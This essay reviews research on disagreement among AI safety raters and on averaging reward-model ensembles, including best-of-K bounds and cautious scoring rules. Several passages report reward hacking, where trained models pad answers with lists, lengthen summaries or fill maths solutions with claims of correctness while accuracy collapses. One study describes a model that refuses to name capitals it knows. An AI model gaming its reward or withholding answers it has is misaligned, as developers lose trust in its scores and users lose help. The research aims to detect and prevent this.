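Developers who lack data on individuals may personalise by group instead, but this can recreate the original problem on a smaller scale. Adding raters' group membership to Gordon and colleagues' model reduced its error from 0.90 to 0.81, and adding each rater's identity reduced it further to 0.61. More than two thirds of the improvement therefore came from differences between people in the same group.

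That is a good reason to model individuals, as jury learning does, and to show how widely a group's members differ. It is also a reason to distrust a chatbot that infers what a user wants from their age or race.

### Limits that bind every user

Some replies affect people who have no say in them. If a user wants help writing a message to frighten a former partner, no reward model in the system represents the partner. Personalizing a reward model may also weaken existing safeguards. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on individual users' choices, its scores on tests of safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%.

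Advocates of personalisation mostly accept this objection. Gârbacea would personalise tone, length, format and level of expertise freely, but would personalise contested values only with safeguards such as user control and exposure to other views. She would apply the same rules to everyone on factual accuracy, safety-critical information and harm to third parties. *One Adapts to Any* suggests using a shared safety model to filter what the personal reward models may choose.

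Under such a scheme, the length of a summary can permanently vary with users' preferences. Advice about the Pell Grant can vary too, although a student who has never heard of the grant won't have expressed a preference for reading about it. On political questions, a chatbot can show several answers side by side. But the right dose of medicine for a child's fever can't depend on the parent's preferences, and neither can the refusal to help threaten someone. A platform that either removes a comment for all readers or leaves it up also has to make a single decision.

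The boundary itself is a collective decision, and people will dispute it. Gârbacea's 40% who want caveats are expressing a taste if the question is about films, but a caveat about mixing two medicines may prevent an injury. A developer again needs one of the collective rules to decide which caveats users may switch off. Separate records are still useful here, because they show that two of the 18 raters objected, and the developer can ask them why before setting the limit.

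## Is disagreement among safety raters noise or information?

Asking two dissenting raters to explain their ratings takes time, and is worthwhile only if objections like theirs are often more than careless mistakes. Most safety datasets have only three to five ratings per item, which is too few to tell. A few research teams have therefore collected far more ratings per item than training requires.

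### A hundred raters on the same conversations

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. One part has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in India and the United States. The other has 350 conversations, and 123 American raters each rated all of them. The researchers dropped 19 of these raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

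Raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any of them, the researchers counted that rater's verdict as unsafe. Just over 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. This rule makes false alarms more likely. A rater who wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of questions would end up with an unsafe verdict on about 15% of harmless conversations.

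*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) measured how well these raters agreed using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Most groups of raters scored between 0.15 and 0.22. At a typical value of 0.17, two randomly chosen raters would disagree on roughly 44% of conversations.

If careless clicking caused all of this disagreement, it would have nothing to do with who the raters were. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested this by dividing the agreement within a demographic group by the agreement between its members and everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that the group's members share a perspective that outsiders don't. They then shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters many times, keeping the ratings fixed, and counted how often a random group produced a ratio as extreme as the real one.

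Age and gender alone made no significant difference. The ratio of agreement within a group to agreement with other people was 1.14 for Latino raters, 1.13 for Black women and 1.26 for White men. It was 0.54 for Asian women, so they agreed with each other less than with other people. White men chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with less than twice as often for the whole pool.

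Random slips would rarely produce a pattern like this, but the evidence for any one group is thin. The pool included only nine White men, and theirs was the only ratio that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Even they agreed little with one another (alpha = 0.22). Most of the disagreement was between people in the same group, as in the jury learning study. The groups that matter also depend on the task. In a second dataset, where 4,309 people from 21 countries rated offensive posts, both age and region made a difference.

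Raters in a group may share a perspective that doesn't reflect any particular insight. They may just have a higher threshold for calling something unsafe. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate disagreement worth keeping from disagreement that better rater training would remove.

### When experts judge the same material

Each of the 350 DICES conversations also has a safety verdict from an in-house trust and safety expert, checked by a panel of five experts. This verdict differed from the majority of ordinary raters on 34% of conversations. On 30%, the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and on 4% the reverse happened. In about 105 conversations, then, a majority vote would have overruled the raters who agreed with the experts.

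The pattern was reversed for images. For *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues recruited 630 raters from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to judge 1,000 AI-generated images together with their prompts. Each image received about 32 ratings on a scale from 0 (safe) to 4, and five experts had already judged it. For 25% of the images, most experts said "safe" but the larger pool leaned towards "unsafe". The gap was widest for stereotypes and other bias. However, experts objected to some violent images that ordinary raters accepted.

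Two design choices made the ordinary raters look more alarmed. The researchers asked how harmful each image was to the rater and how harmful it would be to others, and used the higher answer. They also favoured images on which the experts had disagreed with each other or with the submitter. The five experts had unanimously called 44% of the original collection unsafe, but only 5.5% of the images chosen for the study. Ordinary raters therefore had few chances to overlook harm that the experts agreed on, and the 25% is a poor guide to how often experts miss harm in general.

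The two studies still make it hard to treat expert verdicts as the truth. The DICES experts write the rating guidelines, so a rater who agrees with them may just be good at predicting company policy. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the policy on images may have gaps on stereotypes. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) examined the DICES disagreements more closely and linked them to the structure and content of the conversations and to the raters' reasons. It recommends deciding case by case whether to rely on the experts or the crowd.

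### Does a minority's warning predict harm?

There appears to be no direct evidence that replies flagged by only a minority of raters are more likely to be harmful. No published study seems to have checked whether such replies later harmed users more often than others did, or had experts judge them without seeing the votes to measure how often the experts agreed with the minority.

The DICES comparison comes closest to answering this question, but its totals aren't enough. Since a third of all verdicts were "unsafe", nearly every conversation probably had some unsafe votes, including the ones that the experts passed. It would be more useful to compare conversations that 10%, 20% and 40% of raters called unsafe. If the experts objected much more often as that share rose, even below half, minority votes would be a real warning. The public data are sufficient to calculate this.

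How much a single objection means depends heavily on how often raters object to harmless replies. Suppose three raters judge a reply and each flags it independently with probability $q$. The chance of exactly one flag is

$$P(\text{one flag}) = 3q(1-q)^2$$

Suppose three raters independently flag harmful replies 40% of the time and harmless ones 25% of the time. Exactly one rater will flag 43% of harmful replies and 42% of harmless ones, so a single flag barely helps to tell them apart. If the raters flag harmless replies only 2% of the time, the share of harmless replies with exactly one flag falls to 6%, and a developer should not ignore a single flag.

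In the first case, adding raters can help. Among 100 raters, a harmful reply would get about 40 flags and a harmless one about 25, so the two are easy to tell apart by counting flags. A majority vote would pass both, because fewer than half the raters would flag either one.

### Five ways of training on the same ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the same ratings, handled in five ways, and compared how the models behaved.

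The raters were 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five replies on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The 1,761 replies all answered prompts related to gender, and came from a model without safety training so that some would be offensive. On average, 3.1 people rated each reply. Their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases, counting even a 4 and a 5 as a disagreement.

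The researchers built five training sets from the toxicity ratings and used direct preference optimisation to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each set. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' replies from 0 to 1. The table shows the change in score from the untrained models, pooled across all seven. The label counts are calculated from the size of the dataset, and the last is an estimate based on the overall rate of disagreement.

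| Training set | Toxicity labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Mean of the ratings, rounded | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Consensus filter | About 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did and about six times as much as the consensus filter did. They conclude that disagreement among raters carries information and that the other two methods suppress minority views.

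But the mean, which also merges raters into one number, did about as well as keeping every rating. The experiment is therefore evidence against majority voting and consensus filtering, but hardly any evidence against averaging. The mean also reduced toxicity 57% more than the single rater's rating, although both supply one label per reply. This supports the defenders of averaging, who would expect it if averaging three people's ratings removes some of the noise in each.

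Nor does keeping every rating keep the raters' views apart in the finished model, because training then does the averaging.

Majority voting probably did worse than the mean because a vote ignores how strongly the dissenter objects and because a five-point scale produces many ties. If three raters chose at random, all three would give different ratings 48% of the time. Real raters agree more often than that, but ties must still have been common, and when only two people rated a reply, every disagreement was a tie. The researchers broke ties at random, according to the extended version of the paper. Many of the "majority" ratings may therefore have been one rater's opinion, which would explain why that set did hardly better than the set that used one rater's rating throughout.

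The amount of data could explain much of the consensus filter's poor result. The filter kept perhaps 15% of the replies, which left about a twentieth as many labels as the full set. Data volume is a weaker explanation for the other gaps. The mean and the majority vote had the same number of labels, and keeping every rating tripled that number but improved on the mean by only 0.013. These are only label counts, though, and the researchers don't report how many pairs of preferred and rejected replies each set produced for training.

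Training on the mean ratings of about 260 randomly drawn replies, disputed ones included, would have helped to separate the two explanations. If toxicity had again fallen by only about 0.04, the filter's main fault would be that it throws away data. If it had fallen much further, the model would have to be learning something from the disputed replies that it doesn't learn from the undisputed ones.

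Another of their experiments suggests that the strength of an objection matters. Training on the full five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 after the researchers collapsed the scale to three points and 0.198 after they collapsed it to two. But the two-point version also dropped every neutral rating, so it had less data.

The choice of raters had a smaller effect than the method of combining their ratings. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's, and models trained on women's ratings ended up 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's. The gap between models trained on every rating and models trained on majority votes was more than twice as large.

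All these results are limited because models score higher for being less toxic, whatever the raters wanted. A model that refused every request would score very well, and so would one that overrode a minority of raters who found a reply harmless. The experiment shows which training set reduced toxicity most on one topic, but not which one best represented the raters.

### Inconsistent raters are also more lenient

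Ghafouri and colleagues found that many raters don't agree with themselves, which is a reason for caution about treating all disagreement as information worth keeping. In one public dataset, some people had scored an identical exchange more than once. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" a score of 10, then 50, then 100.

The problem also occurs with serious material. In a second dataset, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

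Inconsistent raters also tended to give lower harm ratings. The more consistent half of the raters rated harm 13 points higher on average than the other half, and inconsistency correlated with harm ratings at −0.65. Removing the least consistent raters therefore raised the mean rating as well as flipping many majority verdicts.

Averaging can't cancel errors like these. Suppose careful raters would give a dangerous prompt 90, but a quarter of the raters click at random on the scale and so average 50. The mean settles at 80, and adding more raters from the same pool doesn't change it, because almost every careless answer is too low when the prompt belongs near the top of the scale.

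The same property of the scale may exaggerate the correlation. Someone who rates nearly everything above 90 has no room to differ from themselves by 15 points, so severe raters will look consistent whether or not they read carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve the reward model.

If the pattern holds elsewhere, a single "safe" among several "harmful" votes is more likely to come from an inconsistent rater than a single "harmful" among several "safe" votes. The two cases would then deserve different treatment, but a majority vote treats them the same.

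These findings conflict less with those of Ali and colleagues than they seem to, because before "keeping every rating", Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, rushing, or giving the same rating on every dimension. Their best result came from data filtered for carelessness but not for disagreement. A developer can likewise drop careless raters and keep disputed items, although Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistency even among people who passed attention checks. Age, politics and other personal traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so a developer has to test raters to find the inconsistent ones.

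### The same words and a different verdict

In these results, disagreement among raters is partly noise and partly information, and the proportions probably vary with the question. One way to study a particular question is to look at what the raters were reacting to. In HateXplain, a public dataset of 20,148 posts, three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice.

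*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found that raters disagreed on about half of the posts. Of 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 (42.6%) involved only the labels "hateful" and "offensive". The researchers say disagreement concentrates at this boundary. But disputes naturally involve "offensive" because it is the middle category, and at least one rater saw nothing wrong with each of the other 57% of disputed posts.

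The highlighted words are better evidence. For each pair of raters, the researchers divided the number of words both highlighted by the number at least one highlighted. When one rater chose "hateful" and the other "offensive", this overlap averaged 0.59, about the same as the 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. People who were skimming or misreading would probably have highlighted different words. It seems more likely that these raters noticed the same insult but set different thresholds for calling it hateful. However, a rater who read carefully and then clicked the wrong label would also produce matching highlights with different labels, and three raters per post are too few to rule that out.

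The researchers then trained BERT in three ways. The first version learned the majority label, the second learned the share of votes for each label, and the third had a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged those outputs at the end. The last column of the table covers each version's errors on posts that raters split between "hateful" and "offensive".

| Trained on | Accuracy, agreed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong |
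|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of votes | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| Each rater separately | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training can't recover the information lost in majority labels, and that developers should change how they collect labels. The accuracy figures only weakly support this because they are measured against the majority label, so a model that sides with the dissenter on a two-to-one split counts as wrong.

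The fall in confidence is better evidence that majority labels lose information. The version trained on them couldn't learn which posts people dispute, so it often gave wrong answers with high confidence. The third version's accuracy may have suffered because some raters had labelled as few as 50 posts, and because averaging all 106 outputs at the last step again lets the majority outweigh dissenters. The study covers one dataset and one small model, so it is weak evidence of how a large chatbot would handle the same disputes.

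### What repeat ratings and recorded reasons would settle

Asking raters the same question twice would show how much of the disagreement is noise. Two people who have the same views and read the question the same way should disagree with each other about as often as one person changes their own answer when asked again. Any disagreement beyond that comes from real differences between people, including differences in how they understand the question.

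In DICES, two raters disagree on roughly 44% of conversations, but each person judged each conversation only once, so the data can't show how much of that disagreement is noise. If the same people changed their own verdicts 40% of the time, nearly all of it would be noise, while at 15%, most of it would not be. A small follow-up study could measure this rate by asking 100 raters to judge five old conversations again after a long gap. That would give 500 repeat verdicts, enough to estimate a rate of 15% to within about 3 percentage points.

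Asking a rater the same question again won't reveal a misunderstanding that the rater applies every time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters who interpret "helpful" differently: some take it to mean informative, others emotionally supportive, and others actionable. Each would pass a consistency test even though they are judging different qualities.

Raters' reasons can show whether their disagreement is noise or information. According to *Just a strange pic* (2025), people who rate the safety of AI-generated images often object to poor image quality, visual distortion, or a picture that doesn't match its prompt. A developer who sees only the votes could mistake a dislike of badly drawn hands for a warning about harm. In the study by Rastogi and colleagues, by contrast, one rater objected to a stereotype that an expert could have missed, explaining that a secretary doesn't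 have to be a woman.

Few raters explain their judgments unless they have to. Comments were optional in that study, and only 8.4% of ratings came with one. Chua and colleagues required a short written reason for every judgment, but they had only 20 participants. The DICES questions and the HateXplain highlights can stand in for written reasons and are easier to collect. A developer can see from a ticked misinformation box what kind of problem the rater saw, but not which claim was false.

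A developer could ask for a repeat rating and a reason only where raters disagree about safety, and then treat the objections differently:

| Second rating | Reason | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Different | None, or a vague one | Give the objection little weight |
| Same | The rater misread the question or disliked the image quality | Correct the instructions and ask again |
| Same | A claim that someone can check, such as a wrong dose | Check it, and follow the minority if it is right |
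| Same | A value that other raters don't share | Choose a collective rule, or let users decide where nobody else is affected |

Even a consistent rater with a good reason may be warning about something that never hurts anyone. To find out how often such warnings prove correct, developers would have to keep the individual ratings after release and compare them with later complaints and incident reports. They can't do this if the dataset stores only the majority label.

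## Do averaged reward scores cancel errors or hide them?

Complaints and incident reports arrive after release, so during training developers have to rely on the reward model's score, which can be wrong even where the raters' labels were right. To reduce such errors, developers often use a reward ensemble, which averages the scores of several reward models. If one model overrates a reply, the others lower the average, unless they overrate it too.

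The reward models in an ensemble usually differ in their random seeds, and all learn from the same people's ratings. The rest of this section is therefore more about models' mistakes than raters' opinions.

### How much error the mean keeps

Write member $j$'s error on a reply as $c + u_j$, where $c$ is the part that all members share and $u_j$ is the member's own part. Suppose each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$. The shared part then has variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and each member's own part has variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Averaging $J$ members shrinks only the second:

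$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean error}) = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{J} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \rho\,\frac{J-1}{J}\right)$$

If $J$ reward models have independent errors, each with variance $\sigma^2$, the error of their mean has variance $\sigma^2/J$. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging five models leaves 60% of a single model's error variance, and averaging a hundred leaves 50.5%. If a single model is typically off by 1 point, the mean of five is off by 0.77 and the mean of a hundred by 0.71, so the last 95 models reduce the error by only 0.06 points.

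Survey statisticians express the same fact as an effective sample size, $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and adding more models at that correlation never raises the effective number above 2.

Real ensembles seem to be about this correlated. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) found that four reward models from three model families were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation between 0.5 and 0.6. The study had to use another reward model, which also makes mistakes, as a stand-in for true quality. When that model underrates a reply, all four members seem to overrate it, so the real correlation may be lower.

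*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) avoided that problem by comparing AI judges with people. Nine language models from seven companies, released in 2024 and 2025, voted on whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Nine independent judges of the same ability would have reached about 94% by majority vote. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent.

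The 100 people were divided on many of the items, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7. They were worth 2.0 on a separate test where they picked the better of two replies, which is closer to a reward model's job.

Using judges from different companies barely helped, because two models from the same company made only slightly more similar errors than two from different companies. Each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

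### Why agreement is weak evidence

Developers often treat disagreement inside an ensemble as a warning that the score is unreliable. The usual measure is the variance of the members' scores for one reply. Since the shared part $c$ moves every score by the same amount, it drops out of this measure. The expected disagreement is

$$\sigma^2(1-\rho)\,\frac{J-1}{J}$$

provided that no member scores everything higher than the others. For five members and $\sigma^2 = 1$:

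| Correlation | Error variance left in the mean | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The two columns add up to 1, so less disagreement means more error left in the mean. The ensemble in the bottom row is the least reliable, even though it looks the most reliable, because its members agree by making the same mistakes.

No statistic computed from an ensemble's scores alone can reveal an error that all its members share. Suppose five members all score a reply close to 3. The reply might deserve a 3, or it might deserve a 0 and every member overrates it by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove that adding any amount to a reply's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. A formula that uses only those scores must therefore give the same result in both cases. Finding a shared error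 requires information from outside the ensemble or an assumption about what the errors look like.

### What a search for high scores finds

A remaining error would matter less if it fell on replies at random. But training looks for high scores, and a reply can score highly by being good or by being overrated. The simplest such search is best-of-$K$, in which the language model writes $K$ replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Afrin and Shihab show that the mean score overstates the winner's quality by an expected amount of at most

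$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the mean's error, if large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution. The bound ignores any constant that the ensemble adds to every reply, since that doesn't affect which one wins.

If all the replies are equally good and the errors are normal and independent from one reply to the next, the expected overstatement can be worked out exactly. In units of one model's typical error:

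| Score used | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Mean of five, correlation 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.94 | 2.51 |
| Mean of a hundred, correlation 0.5 | 1.09 | 1.78 | 2.30 |
| Mean of five, independent | 0.69 | 1.12 | 1.45 |

Moving from one model to five correlated ones makes up for a tenfold increase in search, and then the benefit is used up.

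Averaging also changes the make-up of the error. The part that other models would share accounts for half of the winning reply's overstatement with one model, and five sixths with the mean of five. For the best of 1,000 replies, the shared error is 1.62 with one model and 2.09 with five, so averaging lowers the total overstatement but more strongly favours replies that every model overrates. It also more strongly favours real quality, which raises every model's score too, and this is why ensembles usually help anyway.

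Afrin and Shihab chose among 32 real replies using either one particular reward model or an ensemble of four. The ensemble reduced the scores' overstatement of quality by a third with one language model and by nearly half with another, but it narrowed the quality gap between the chosen reply and the best one available by only 10% and 16%.

Reinforcement learning searches for longer than best-of-$K$ and learns from earlier scores. The bound still applies if the errors stay as small on later replies as on earlier ones. But the errors often grow, because the language model drifts towards text unlike anything in the reward models' training data.

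### Four ways to combine five scores

The mean isn't the only option. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared it with two more cautious rules. One takes the lowest score that any member gives. The other subtracts a penalty for disagreement, equal to the variance of the scores times a weight $\lambda$:

$$R_{\text{lowest}} = \min_j r_j \qquad\qquad R_{\text{penalised}} = \bar{r} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(r_j - \bar{r})^2$$

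This example applies the rules and the median to four invented replies about a child's fever, with $\lambda = 0.5$. Reply A gives a wrong dose, and only one member marks it down. Reply B is dull, but one member greatly overrates it. Reply C also gives a wrong dose, but no member marks it down. Reply D is correct and plain.

| Reply | Scores | Mean | Median | Lowest | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
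| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The mean ranks the correct reply last. The median puts D above B but ignores the lone objection to A. Both cautious rules put D above A and B. All four rules put C first.

Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation where a large reward model stood in for human raters and labelled pairs of replies to 46,000 prompts. They trained five much smaller reward models on these labels, each with a different random seed, and repeated this after swapping a random 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then used the rules to pick the best of up to 12,500 replies to each prompt, and scored the chosen replies with the large model.

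All three rules beat a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. But with noisy labels, the mean showed reward hacking, unlike the other two rules. Past a certain point, more search made the selected outputs worse.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced reward hacking but did not end it. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the starting model stopped the hacking with no visible loss of quality. With a single reward model, stopping it took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the quality of the replies.

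The researchers also tracked how much the members disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the language model was trained to raise the mean, but only by about 20% under the disagreement penalty. So some of the replies the language model had found were like B. An ensemble can reveal this kind of error, and the experiment produced many such errors because the wrong labels were random and the simulated rater had none of the habits that a crowd of people might pass on to every reward model.

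### Failures that every member shares

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), a Google study that used human labels for two of its three tasks, reached a less optimistic conclusion. The researchers suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained model would be too alike, so they pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes and fine-tuned every copy five times. This gave them 25 reward models for each task and size. From these they built five-member ensembles of two kinds, one with members from separate pretraining runs and one with members that shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning.

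The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each scored the same 16 replies, their top-scoring replies differed more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often, and they gave too high a score to the replies that the others scored highest.

For summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model judged how often the top-scoring summary beat one from the starting model:

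| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, separate pretraining | 90.0% |

Pretraining each reward model separately more than doubled the gain from averaging their scores. It also multiplies the cost, since a developer would have to pretrain several large models just to score replies.

Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all five reward models shared, even when they were pretrained separately. A chatbot trained for helpfulness wrote about half of its answers as lists. In the human data, about 8% of answers were lists, and lists were as common among rejected answers as preferred ones. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. A model trained to summarize news accurately wrote short summaries and left out numbers, because a summary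 with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well for replies near the border between good and bad, but poorly for replies far from the training data, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Their own evaluation had a similar problem, because the larger reward model they used was trained on the same data as the ensemble. A language model not trained on those data detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did.

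Choosing a different rule made little difference in this study. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the lowest score was the worst overall. Later results were similar. Fu and Xue used ensembles of four small reward models to predict which of two replies people found more helpful. The mean was right 55.0% of the time, the lowest score 54.8% and the disagreement penalty 54.6%. Afrin and Shihab used ensembles of five to pick from 32 answers to school mathematics problems. The mean picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems and the best single member for 7.5%, and no other rule was clearly better than the mean. The language model in that test rarely solved a problem, so the test could have missed a modest difference between rules. Still, the results are what we would expect if most of the errors that matter look like reply C, which every rule gets wrong.

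### A convergence proof and a collapse

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple, 2026) proves a guarantee for averaging reward models. It considers a language model trained as well as possible against the mean of $n$ reward models, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. As $n$ grows, the trained model's true quality approaches that of a model trained on a perfect reward. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many reward models would halve it.

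The theorem assumes that the reward models are independent draws from one training process and that, for every reply, the process's scores are right on average. The second assumption rules out shared error by definition. If the process overrates lists, the average converges just as reliably to a reward that overrates them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic bias to future work.

The two conditions are also hard to meet together. If every run uses the same labels, the runs are independent only conditional on those labels, and any bias in the labels then affects every run.

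In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) show what can happen when the second condition fails. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics without giving it the answers. After each solution, an evaluator model was given the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes". At first, the model served as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as in training with the real answers. But when training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with stock claims that the answer had to be correct.

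The researchers then averaged the rewards from the language model itself and three other evaluators from different developers. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. The language model had learned phrasings that most of the evaluators rewarded.

Averaging away one evaluator's low score is unlikely to explain this collapse. The reward was an average of log probabilities, so a single very low probability would have reduced it sharply. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and one gives it 1%, the average probability is 75%, but the average logarithm is the same as if all four had given it 31%. The reward kept rising, so very low probabilities must have been rare.

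### When one member notices the problem

Replies A and C both contain a wrong dose, but they need different remedies. For reply A, the ensemble's individual scores already contain information about the error, but averaging hides it. A more cautious rule for combining the scores can recover it.

Suppose each of the five reward models in an ensemble independently marks down 30% of dangerous replies and, by mistake, 5% of sound ones. If one objection is enough to reject a reply, which is roughly what happens when the ensemble uses its lowest score, it catches 83% of the dangerous replies, compared with 16% under a majority vote. But it also rejects 23% of the sound replies, compared with 0.1% under the vote. A developer might accept that many mistaken rejections for questions about medicines but not for recipes.

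Sound but unusual replies are marked down most, because reward models disagree most about text unlike their training data. A correct answer that four members rate highly and one wrongly rates low gets the same scores as reply A. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that using the lowest score can reduce performance for this reason, though it didn't in their tests. The disagreement penalty is easier to soften, since the developer can lower $\lambda$. It works best in cases like reply B, where one member overrates a reply. However, it penalizes a reply in the same way whether the one outlying score is low or high.

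Taking the lowest score, like max-min training, requires reward models with a common zero point. Averaging works without one, because changing a model's zero point shifts the mean by the same amount for every reply to a prompt. To align the zero points, Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

Researchers are still developing cautious rules. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends the lowest-score rule to training without a separate reward model. It uses the lowest of several estimates of the reward implied by the language models themselves. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) combines this caution with the idea behind distributional preference learning. It uses a formula to turn each reply's predicted distribution of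 rewards into a single reward that allows for the uncertainty.

A cautious rule, such as taking the lowest score, would also give more weight to knowledge that few raters have, but only if at least one reward model has learned it. Five reward models trained on the same pooled labels will probably all miss the incorrectly held cane. If a developer trained one of the five on labels from blind raters, a low score from that model would be enough to lower the combined score under the cautious rule, whereas it would count for only a fifth of the mean.

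### When no member notices it

Reply C needs a check from outside the ensemble. In the mathematics experiment, Rentschler and Roberts added such a check by returning to a single evaluator and giving it the correct answer for some of the prompts. With answers for 10% of the prompts, accuracy stayed stable through the long training run, and with 1% it fell only slightly.

One plausible reason is the logarithm. Once the stock phrases have pushed "Yes" close to 100% everywhere, adding more of them gains almost nothing. On a prompt where the evaluator can see that the answer is wrong, "Yes" may fall to a tiny probability, and the drop in its logarithm is large enough to outweigh many small gains elsewhere.

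School mathematics problems have known answers, but an expert or another model has to check most of what a chatbot writes, and another model may not be good enough. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models that they had kept out of their ensembles to serve as outside checks. The two ranked answers to mathematics problems somewhat similarly, with a correlation of 0.42, but on open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21. The researchers also derived a formal limit on how far a search could mislead an ensemble, but with 80 pairs of checked answers it was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a tight limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

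More varied members would also help, if developers could get them. Kohli estimates that halving the correlation between the nine judges' errors would make the judges equivalent to 3.5 independent votes, up from 2.2.

Shared errors can also be errors of excessive doubt, which caution makes worse. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if an AI judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" scored 0.5. Lenient judges accepted so many wrong answers that the models never learned to say "I don't know", so the researchers made the judges stricter.

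One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On questions it had not trained on, Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models, then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. It still named the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

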